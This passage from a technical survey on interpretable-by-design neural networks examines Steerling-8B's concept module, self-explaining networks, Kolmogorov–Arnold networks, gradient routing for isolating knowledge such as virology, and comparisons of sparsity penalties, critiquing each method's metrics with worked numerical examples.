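| Random | (−10, 7) | (4, −2) | (9, −4) | (3, 1) |

The output matrix receives the same vector in both rows, so the predictions are identical. Deleting the module from the finished model and sending $h$ straight to the output matrix would not change the answer. By Gao and colleagues' test of causal necessity, the module therefore looks more like a description of $h$ than a step in computing the answer.

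A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to a sparse autoencoder and raises a related worry that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't influence its decisions. The exact algebra doesn't rule this out, because it holds for random concepts too. Whether the concepts influence the prediction depends on how they were trained.

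### How training gives the parts their meaning

Steerling-8B trains with four losses, all with equal weight. One is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens, which uses $\bar h$.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the model combines the activations of the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

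If the activations were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept appears at least once. For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.3=0.784$. The loss is then 0.24 if the chunk has the label and 1.53 if it doesn't.

One token with a high activation is enough to satisfy the rule, which makes sense because a concept may occur in a single phrase. But many tokens with low activations can satisfy it too. A chunk of 150 masked tokens with activations of 0.01 each also gives 0.78, although the activations don't show where the concept is. The formula also counts every unlabelled concept as absent, even though the labelling model may have missed it.

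The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts. It adds up the vectors of the concepts labelled as present, subtracts the total from $h$, and penalizes the squared distance between $\hat u$ and what remains. If $\hat u$ matched that target, the residual would contain only the known concepts' errors.

The independence loss penalizes covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones represent. Like the decorrelation penalties on neurons, it can miss nonlinear dependence. Gradients from the reconstruction and independence losses reach only the unknown concepts, so only the prediction and concept losses train the transformer.

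Dropout on the residual, which randomly sets part of $\varepsilon$ to zero during training, encourages the model to use its concepts for prediction. If dropout removed the whole residual in the example, the well-trained concepts would still give (2.5, 0.5), close to the original (3, 1), while the random ones would give (−6, 5). The dropout rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in a final stage of 150 billion tokens. Most of the residual therefore remained, and the model never had to predict without it.

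Training also gradually replaces true labels with predictions. At first, it uses the labels in place of the known activations and the exact remainder in place of the unknown part. These add up to $h$, so the output matrix initially learns from much the same signal as in an ordinary model. The probability of using the true values falls to one half during the main run. In the final stage, the known concepts move to predictions alone, while the unknown ones use only predictions from the start of that stage.

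This schedule is a compromise with the method of Koh and colleagues. It limits leakage by training the output matrix on true labels, but the model also learns to work with its own mistakes. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues reduced the share of true labels to zero during the main run. Benchmark results hardly changed, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. A good deal of a concept vector's meaning therefore comes from using true labels to make predictions, rather than from the concept loss alone.

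Madsen and colleagues track concept loss, independence, contribution and alignment, none of which directly measures leakage. Leakage could return in the final stage, when the prediction loss acts on predicted activations, with none replaced by true labels.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution by taking the absolute size of each term in a token's score:

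$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The average was 0.851 after the main run, 0.876 after the final stage and 0.893 after instruction tuning. In its model announcement, *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs reports a share of over 84% and takes it as a sign that editing the concepts will change the model's output.

The measure can overstate the role of the concepts because it ignores signs. Suppose the known concepts add 50 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 50, and the residual adds 10. The concept contribution is 100/110, or 91%, but the net score of 10 comes entirely from the residual. A better test would be to delete the residual from the trained model and measure how much worse its predictions become, as Ley and colleagues did for PRISM.

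The closest test removed the residual before training, again at about 1.5 billion parameters, which makes the concept contribution 100% by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The validation loss was also higher throughout training, so Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. Guide Labs describes the residual on its software page as a "small correction term", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

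The residual may matter so much because the designers saved memory on the unknown concepts. They build the vectors for all 101,196 from 256 shared vectors instead of storing each one separately, so $\hat u$ can vary in at most 256 directions. The hidden state has 2,304 dimensions in the test model and 4,096 in Steerling-8B. Without the residual, any part of the hidden state outside those 256 directions has to pass through the known concepts or be lost.

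Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported earlier results that fit this explanation. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, they described a version with no residual and no shared vectors, and found that models with and without concepts had almost the same learning curves. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so the shared vectors are only a plausible cause.

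It is also unclear how much of the contribution comes from concepts people have named, because the measure adds the known and unknown parts together. The reconstruction loss pushes everything without a label into the unknown part. Giving each unknown concept a free vector raised the total contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 in the test model, which suggests that the unknown part contributes a substantial share. From the final stage on, up to 128 unknown concepts are active for each token, compared with 32 known ones. An unknown concept may have a clear meaning, but somebody has to find it afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder's features.

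Like PRISM, the module explains only the last step, not how the 32 transformer layers before it computed a concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

### Steering with the concept vectors

If the model relies on its concept vectors, adding one to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts, adding the vector in several layers before the concept module. They compared it with naming and describing the concept in the prompt. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column combines the averages of these scores so that a low average on either one greatly lowers the result.

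| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Concept vector, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Concept vector, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Steering also failed on many less frequent concepts. Roughly a third never activated in the module, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The researchers attribute this to training, which had not included added vectors.

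The architecture makes such failures possible because the module uses separate weights to detect a concept in the hidden state and to store the vector that the concept contributes. Adding that vector to the hidden state therefore does not necessarily cause the module to detect the concept.

In the final stage, Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to respond to the concept vectors. They used about 400 million individually labelled tokens and added each concept's vector at the tokens that expressed it. One loss trained the module to activate the right concept, and another trained the model to give more probability to words typical of that concept. Steering improved, but its combined score only matched what prompting had achieved earlier. So the concept vectors influence what the model writes, but reliable control required extra training beyond the decomposition.

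Suppressing a concept caused a different problem by raising the scores of unrelated words. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words about publishing, but raised those of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose rows in the output matrix point in roughly the opposite direction to the vector. Madsen and colleagues now lower only the scores that the concept raises.

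### What the module costs

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small disadvantage that doesn't grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, each with and without the concept module. Excluding the module, the models had about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each of four amounts of compute, they estimated the best model size and the loss it would reach.

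They then fitted a power law to the lowest losses. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss of next-token models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11% without concepts and 15% with them. Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, not a disadvantage that grows with scale.

The concept library is the same size for every model, so the concept module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts are therefore unusually poor for their compute. This makes the later gains look larger, so the steeper improvement doesn't mean that concepts help large models. The results do show that the performance penalty from adding concepts did not grow within the range tested. For the models with concepts, that range covered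 about a thirtyfold increase in compute, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the top of the range.

Predictions that far out depend heavily on the formula. A simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, and a formula with a minimum achievable loss predicted 2.61, while the actual loss was 2.72. The second prediction was reasonably close, but this doesn't show what loss an otherwise identical model without concepts would have reached, and the matched comparisons stop at 5 billion parameters.

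A small loss in predictive performance is also less surprising than it may seem, because the finished module passes $h$ on unchanged and can harm predictions only through its effects on training. Without the residual, the module does restrict what is passed on, and removing it made the test model's predictions noticeably worse.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the base models and over six benchmarks, some of them different, for the instruction-tuned versions.

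| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The six base models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower in relative terms, which Madsen and colleagues round to 10%. It beats the two weakest models but is well behind the other four. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of its peers.

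These gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone, because the models also differ in data, compute and training method. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses have other known causes. Its main run masked too much of the text late in training, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Later training raised that score from 30% to 46%. Less than a tenth of the main run's text was mathematics or code, which helps explain why the model was weak at both.

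### Do larger models become easier to interpret?

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability metrics improved with compute, in both diffusion and next-token models. Concept loss measures how well the module detects labelled concepts in new text, and independence loss measures how much the known and unknown parts overlap. For known concept alignment, a language model looks at the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name.

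The table compares Steerling-8B with two forecasts from the smaller models. One forecast uses only total compute, and the other treats model size and the number of training tokens separately.

| Metric | Better if | Steerling-8B | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 |
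| Concept contribution | higher | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

Concept loss and independence loss were also training losses. Their improvement shows that larger models learned those objectives better and that this carried over to new text, as one would expect of most losses. Concept contribution was not a training loss, but the reconstruction loss and the dropout on the residual both encourage it. Of the four measures, alignment depends least on the training losses, because no loss in the main run connected a concept's vector to particular words. The steering losses in the final stage did reward such connections, but the alignment score had already reached 3.73 by then and rose only to 3.77.

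Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 doesn't show whether the model detects concepts well, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the held-out test of the labelling model, each chunk received about eight concepts. If that is typical, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Ismail and colleagues used a more informative measure, AUC, which compares the scores of chunks that contain a concept with those of chunks that don't. By that measure, detection stayed flat as their models grew.

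The independence loss has a weakness too, because it would give a perfect score to useless concepts. If the known concepts contributed the same vector to every token, their covariance with the unknown part would be zero. The metric rose sharply in the last third of the main run, when the model saw more heavily masked text and relied more on its own predictions. The final stage lowered it from 1.91 to 1.55, and instruction tuning raised it to 2.86.

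Whether Steerling-8B did well on this metric depends on which forecast is used. Madsen and colleagues emphasize that its independence loss was lower than the forecast from compute. But the loss was more than twice the forecast from size and tokens, although that formula had fitted the smaller models more closely.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, while alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text. This may be because a wider hidden state has more room for a concept library of fixed size, while more text clarifies what each concept means. But with 33,732 known concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the concepts are still in superposition, even though each concept's direction is now labelled.

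## Hybrids without concept labels

Steerling-8B got its concepts from labels on 11 billion chunks of text. Self-explaining networks, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and gradient routing don't need anyone to decide in advance what a unit means. All three combine a special structure with some pressure during training, and none works as intended without both.

### Self-explaining networks

A linear model is easy to read because every feature has a fixed coefficient. If an extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to one predicted house price, it adds 2,000 euros to all of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum but let the coefficients vary with the input:

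$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the input, and a neural network computes its coefficient, $\theta_i(x)$. The concepts can be the raw input features, or a second network can learn them. Learned concepts are trained so that a decoder can rebuild the input from them and only a few are active at a time. Unlike in a concept bottleneck, people work out what each concept means after training, by looking at the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

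The weighted sum alone rules out almost nothing. Take any network $F$, use the raw features as concepts, and set

$$\theta_i(x)=\frac{F(x)}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x_i$$

The sum then equals $F(x)$ for every input except zero. If $F$ outputs 10 for the input (1, 2), the coefficients are 2 and 4, and $2\times1+4\times2=10$. These coefficients don't explain the output, because their ratio depends only on the input. For (1, 2), the second would be twice the first whatever $F$ computes.

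A penalty therefore has to make the coefficients behave like those of a linear model, at least for similar inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\bigl\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\bigr\rVert$$

The first term is how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The matrix $J_h$ contains the derivative of each concept with respect to each input feature, so the second term is how the output would change if the coefficients stayed fixed. The difference between the two arises because the coefficients also change with the input.

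The earlier network that computes $x_1x_2$ with coefficients $x_2$ and 0 has coefficients of 2 and 0 at the input (3, 2). The output's sensitivities to the two features are 2 and 3, so the penalty is 3. Splitting the output equally between the features, with coefficients of 1 and 1.5, lowers the penalty to about 1.8. The penalty can't reach zero without an offset term, because coefficients of 2 and 3 would give an output of 12 instead of 6. A strong penalty therefore discourages the network from multiplying features at all.

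To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the point where the coefficients changed most relative to the concepts:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert}$$

On data about breast cancer and criminal defendants, the stability of explanations traded off against accuracy, although the penalty often improved both. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting. Without the penalty, slightly altered versions of the same digit got very different and sometimes contradictory explanations.

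Self-explaining networks were also much more stable than LIME and the other post-hoc methods in the comparison. This result is partly convincing, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could search their own networks more thoroughly for unstable points, which should have made those networks look less stable. LIME was so slow that they allowed only 40 evaluations per search. But when a network learns its concepts, the stability score depends on the scale of those concepts. Multiplying every concept by ten and dividing every coefficient by ten makes the score 100 times better without changing any prediction. The penalty itself doesn't depend on scale in this way.

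Without the weighted sum, there would be no coefficients to read. Even with both the sum and the penalty, the explanation covers only the final sum, because the network that computes the coefficients is opaque. A user can see that diagonal strokes counted in favour of a 7, but not why they got that much weight.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) aim to make every step readable. Their name comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which says that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. The one-variable functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, therefore allowed any number of layers of any width, in the hope that smooth functions would then be enough. (Liu had also led the work on BIMT.)

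In a KAN, each connection has its own learned curve, and each node adds up the results:

$$x^{\text{next}}_j=\sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

The curves are mainly splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Each curve has one input, so anyone can plot it whatever the weights are. If being able to plot the curves is enough, a KAN is a constraint method. But a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 curves, and a person who has looked at all of them may still not know what the layer does. Liu and colleagues want people to be able to rewrite the network as a formula. KANs are hybrids by that standard, because they also need penalties that remove most of the curves.

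One penalty is a version of L1. The size of a curve, $|\phi|_1$, is its average absolute output over the training inputs, and the penalty adds up the sizes. The other penalty is the entropy of each layer:

$$S=-\sum_{i,j}p_{ji}\ln p_{ji},\qquad p_{ji}=\frac{|\phi_{j,i}|_1}{\text{total size of the layer's curves}}$$

Liu and colleagues found that L1 alone did not make KANs sparse enough. Two curves of size 1 have the same L1 penalty as one curve of size 2 and one of size 0, but their entropy is 0.69 rather than zero. Part of the problem may also be that a KAN can lower the L1 penalty without changing its output, by dividing every curve in one layer by ten and making every curve in the next layer ten times steeper. This doesn't change the entropy of either layer, because the relative sizes of the curves within each layer stay the same.

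### From curves to a formula

In one example, Liu and colleagues generated data from

$$f(x,y)=\exp\bigl(\sin(\pi x)+y^2\bigr)$$

and followed a hypothetical user who doesn't know the formula. The user starts with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. After training with both penalties, four of the hidden nodes appear useless. Automatic pruning keeps a node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both exceed a small threshold, and here it keeps one node and three curves.

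The remaining curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user tells the program to replace each curve with the matching function, or asks it to suggest one. The program fits the constants in $c\,g(ax+b)+d$, where $g$ is the chosen function, and then trains them further. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the program prints the original formula, with 3.14 in place of $\pi$. For $x=0.5$ and $y=1$, the hidden node receives $1+1=2$ and the output is $e^2$, or about 7.39.

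Without the penalties, the computation could be spread across the five hidden nodes, and none of the 15 curves would have to resemble a sine. An ordinary network, which lacks these curves, might end up with few connections if trained with the penalties, but it would have to combine several neurons to approximate the sine.

The example suits KANs because the formula is already a sum of one-variable functions inside another function. KANs have to multiply indirectly. One trained to compute $xy$ kept two hidden nodes and used the identity $2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$. For Einstein's rule for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, Liu and colleagues expected to need five layers, but training found a solution with two. It uses a trick known to physicists: convert each velocity to a quantity called rapidity, add the two, and convert back. Someone who didn't know about rapidity might find the smaller network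 harder to understand than the larger one.

### Speed and accuracy of KANs

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs usually took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, derived formulas for the size and computation of each layer. For each connection, a KAN with cubic splines on five intervals has 11 parameters and needs about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an ordinary network.

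Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks at equal size and at equal computation. At equal size, KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks, but at equal computation the two were roughly level. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. When the researchers gave ordinary networks spline activation functions, the networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. So KANs' accuracy on formulas seems to come from the splines, not from putting a separate curve on every connection. The comparison does not show whether people could turn an ordinary network with splines into a formula as easily as a KAN.

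Later work also found that KANs are slow to train. On 12 tabular datasets, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as ordinary networks and took more than 30 seconds to train, while ordinary networks rarely took more than five. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of intrinsic interpretability, Hou and colleagues showed in 2025 that KANs often train unstably and fall behind ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

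For interpretability, the conversion to a formula matters more than speed. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) reports that accuracy fell when researchers replaced the trained curves with formulas, even after considerable manual effort to find good formulas. The formula is then a simplified description of the network, much like the trees in tree regularization. Users can avoid the mismatch between formula and network by making predictions with the formula, but they must accept its lower accuracy.

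### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, argue that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control where it learns a few things that matter for safety, such as hazardous knowledge. The labels in their method mark training data, for example as text about viruses, but don't specify what any neuron should represent.

Gradient routing leaves the network's output unchanged and alters only what it learns from each example. Each activation $a$ gets a mask $m$, which depends on the example's label:

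$$\tilde a=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks gradients. Later layers therefore receive $a$ for any mask $m$, but the gradient flowing back is multiplied by $m$. Suppose the gradients for two activations are 0.4 and −0.2. A mask of (1, 0) changes them to 0.4 and 0, so the example updates the weights behind the first activation but not those behind the second.

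Cloud and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16. They also added an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers and a penalty on correlations between the halves. To see what the bottom half contained, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from it alone. If the split worked, this decoder should rebuild 5–9 well and 0–4 poorly.

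| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing and L1 only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The digits separated only when routing was combined with an L1 penalty. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5–9 produced a code that was just as good for rebuilding 0–4, because digits share strokes and features learned from an 8 also describe a 3. Routing controls which images train the bottom half, but that half can still represent the other images. The penalty discourages it from keeping information that isn't needed to rebuild 5–9. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split required heavy regularization and careful settings. In a similar experiment with photographs, routing substantially reduced accuracy.

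In language models, the structure is a reserved set of neurons that developers can delete after training. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and routed words from stories about trees and forests to extra neurons. Deleting these neurons made the model worse at such stories. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect.

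The results were less clean in a model with 700 million parameters, where they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had clearly learned much more than virology. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text.

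### Larger models and missing labels

Gradient routing is most useful when only some of the dangerous text is labelled, since developers with complete labels could simply leave that text out of training. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in which labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part, and the network then also uses those features for similar unlabelled text. Because the features already reduce the error on that text, less error remains to drive learning in the rest of the network.

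Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) masked the gradients of weights instead of the gradients of activations. Masking an activation's gradient also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and it still lets the example update the weights that take the activation as input. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one attention head and 64 neurons per layer for Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish text had no label. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, which measures leakage, was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

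They also found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish part, as absorption predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why it learned so little Spanish.

Biology is harder to separate from other subjects than Spanish is from English. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, their method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same level of general performance. It needed about 5 to 6% more compute. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, compared with 13 million for a method that removes knowledge after training.

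*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. A module runs on text about its subject and on a random share of general text. The aim is to serve several versions of a model from one training run, for example by switching on the virology module only for trusted users.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. In a test with half the labels missing, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. Filtering has to treat unlabelled virology as general text, while the modular model trains all its parts on unlabelled text. With complete labels, the modular models closely matched filtered ones from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but so did models with small add-ons trained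 separately for each subject. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the researchers don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would preserve the separation.

Knowing where a model stores knowledge doesn't explain how the model uses it. Roland and colleagues note that their method doesn't constrain the representations inside each part. One of their models has a virology module with 49 million parameters. Developers can switch this module off and see which predictions get worse, but its neurons may be as polysemantic as any others.

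Routing can give a single coordinate a clear meaning. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's residual stream, and that coordinate also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They suggest that routing many words to many neurons could make a network's internal representations transparent, but suspect that simple attempts would lead to high training loss.

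## What comparisons between the families show

Researchers usually compare an interpretable network with an ordinary one, using their own model, data and measure. Few have compared methods from different families on the same model. Yang and colleagues compared several architectures in their chess test but included no penalties. hisku compared three penalties with a TopK constraint in a small language model.

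### Three penalties and a constraint on one model

hisku trained 11 versions of a six-layer transformer on TinyStories for 50,000 steps each, changing only the penalty or the activation rule. The model has about 30 million parameters, about 10.6 million of them outside the token embeddings, and 1,536 neurons in each MLP layer. One penalty discouraged correlations between neurons (hisku calls it an orthogonality penalty), another was L1 on the activations, and the third penalized the entropy of each neuron's activity across kinds of context. The TopK versions let only the most active 10% or 25% of neurons fire.

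Entropy is high when a neuron responds in many kinds of context. A neuron that responds equally in four kinds has an entropy of 2 bits, while one with 85% of its activity in one kind and 5% in each of the others has 0.85 bits. hisku used the same entropy to score each model's polysemanticity, and also rated 20 random neurons per model by hand.

| Method | Setting | Polysemanticity | Perplexity | Monosemantic neurons out of 20 |
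|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | baseline | 19.8 | 5 |
| Orthogonality penalty | λ = 0.01 | +15% | about 21.3 | 4 |
| Entropy penalty | λ = 0.001 | −20% | about 20.3 | 7 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.001 | −5% | about 22.8 | not reported |
| TopK | 10% active | −30% | 20.5 | 9 |

The orthogonality penalty cut correlations by about 40%, yet the neurons became more polysemantic. hisku's explanation is that the penalty keeps neurons from overlapping but doesn't reduce the number of features they have to represent. Another possible reason is that features in real text are correlated. Kings and castles, for example, tend to appear in the same stories. Suppose these two features, $x$ and $y$, each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Two neurons that each represent one feature would be monosemantic, but their covariance would incur a penalty. If the second neuron computes $y-0.5x$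 instead, the covariance is zero, but that neuron responds to both features.

Miller and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they made the directions in a sparse autoencoder orthogonal rather than making the activations uncorrelated. Two directions can be orthogonal even if their features often occur together.

In hisku's experiment, L1 reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but hisku thinks it mostly made all activations weaker instead of making neurons more selective. L1 also worsened perplexity by three points, which may be avoidable. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* applied L1 to models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and reduced the average number of active neurons per layer to between 24 and 39. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. Those models used ReLU, and the researchers chose the L1 coefficient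 after trying more than hisku's two values. They did not test whether the neurons became easier to interpret, so their results don't contradict hisku's finding that L1 barely reduced polysemanticity.

The larger models also show that a penalty on average activity can still let some tokens activate many neurons. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average token. Under the strongest penalty, the average fell below one active neuron, but a few tokens still activated several hundred. Pieces of web links activated the fewest neurons, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. This pattern is consistent with hisku's concern that a penalized network might keep opaque representations for difficult inputs. A TopK gate prevents such exceptions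 because it limits the number of active neurons for every token.

### How far to trust the ranking

TopK did best on every measure in the table except perplexity, where the entropy penalty was slightly better. But about 35% of the TopK model's neurons never fired on the validation text. If a dead neuron counts as having zero entropy, these neurons alone would lower the average score by about 35%, even if the live ones were no more selective than before. This problem affects the hand ratings less, because a dead neuron has no activating examples to rate. However, nine of the 20 TopK neurons were rated monosemantic, only four more than in the ordinary model. If the two models were equally monosemantic, samples of this size would still differ by at least four neurons about a quarter of the time. Like the judges in the SoLU test, hisku looked only at the examples that activated each neuron most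 strongly.

The entropy penalty has an unfair advantage because it trains the model on the same score hisku uses to evaluate it. That score also depends on how the contexts are divided up. A neuron that responds to both "dog" and "feather" could score well if both count as animal contexts, while one that fires at the start of every sentence would score badly despite its simple rule. When hisku looked at individual neurons, the penalty seemed to have made them specialize in broad categories rather than single features.

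hisku trained each version only once. In the autoencoder experiments of Locatello and colleagues, about 41% of the variation in disentanglement scores came from the random seed, so repeated runs might change the order of hisku's methods.

The penalties also worked only in a narrow range of $\lambda$, from about 0.001 to 0.01. At 0.01, the entropy penalty harmed predictions much more than at 0.001, without a matching gain. At 0.1, the model largely collapsed and its neurons became more polysemantic. hisku reports no measurable effect below 0.001 but lists no runs there. The tested values were also ten times apart, so a better setting could lie between them.

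Even hisku's ordinary model predicted the stories poorly. Its perplexity was 19.8, while the formula of Korznikov and colleagues implies about 4.2 for the Sparse Transformer, which was trained on the same collection. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that hisku's models needed much more training. hisku plans longer runs to see whether the gains in interpretability last.

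hisku also trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models and got conflicting results. The TopK model's activations needed fewer active directions, which is a better L0, but the reconstruction error was higher. hisku suspects that TopK forces activations to be sparse while leaving the underlying features entangled.

A simpler explanation is that L0 and reconstruction error trade off in any autoencoder. For the activations (4, 1), keeping both numbers gives an L0 of 2 and a squared error of 0, while keeping only the 4 gives an L0 of 1 and a squared error of 1. The balance between the two depends on the autoencoder's sparsity penalty and the size of the activations. A fair test would compare different models' errors at the same L0.

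### Why other results don't fit on one scale

Results from different studies are even harder to compare, because the studies measure different things. Barez and colleagues propose that every evaluation should check whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether the finding holds with a new random seed or a reworded input. It should also check whether the identified parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether the explanation helps people. They argue that no single check is enough. The usual measures cover one or two of them at most.

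A neuron's interpretability score depends on which examples the judge sees. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the neurons of Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a wider, sparser one. On examples with the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but on examples from the whole range of activations they were noticeably harder to interpret. The tests of SoLU and MoE-X used different activation ranges, so their results can't show which design has the clearer neurons.

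A neuron can also detect a concept well in a test without representing it. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and found an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the passage that most strongly activated the neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A neuron can get a high AUC by responding moderately to the phrase and strongly to something else that rarely occurs in the test.

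Circuit size depends on what researchers count. Arora and colleagues could describe subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, but needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI count connections, Drori counts nodes, and Korznikov and colleagues count only MLP neurons, so a 12-neuron circuit in a Sparse Transformer isn't the same size as a 12-node circuit in a weight-sparse one. Size also depends on when researchers stop pruning. One team may stop when the circuit keeps 95% of the original probability, and another when it reaches a fixed loss. Pruning also sometimes finds a small circuit that the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

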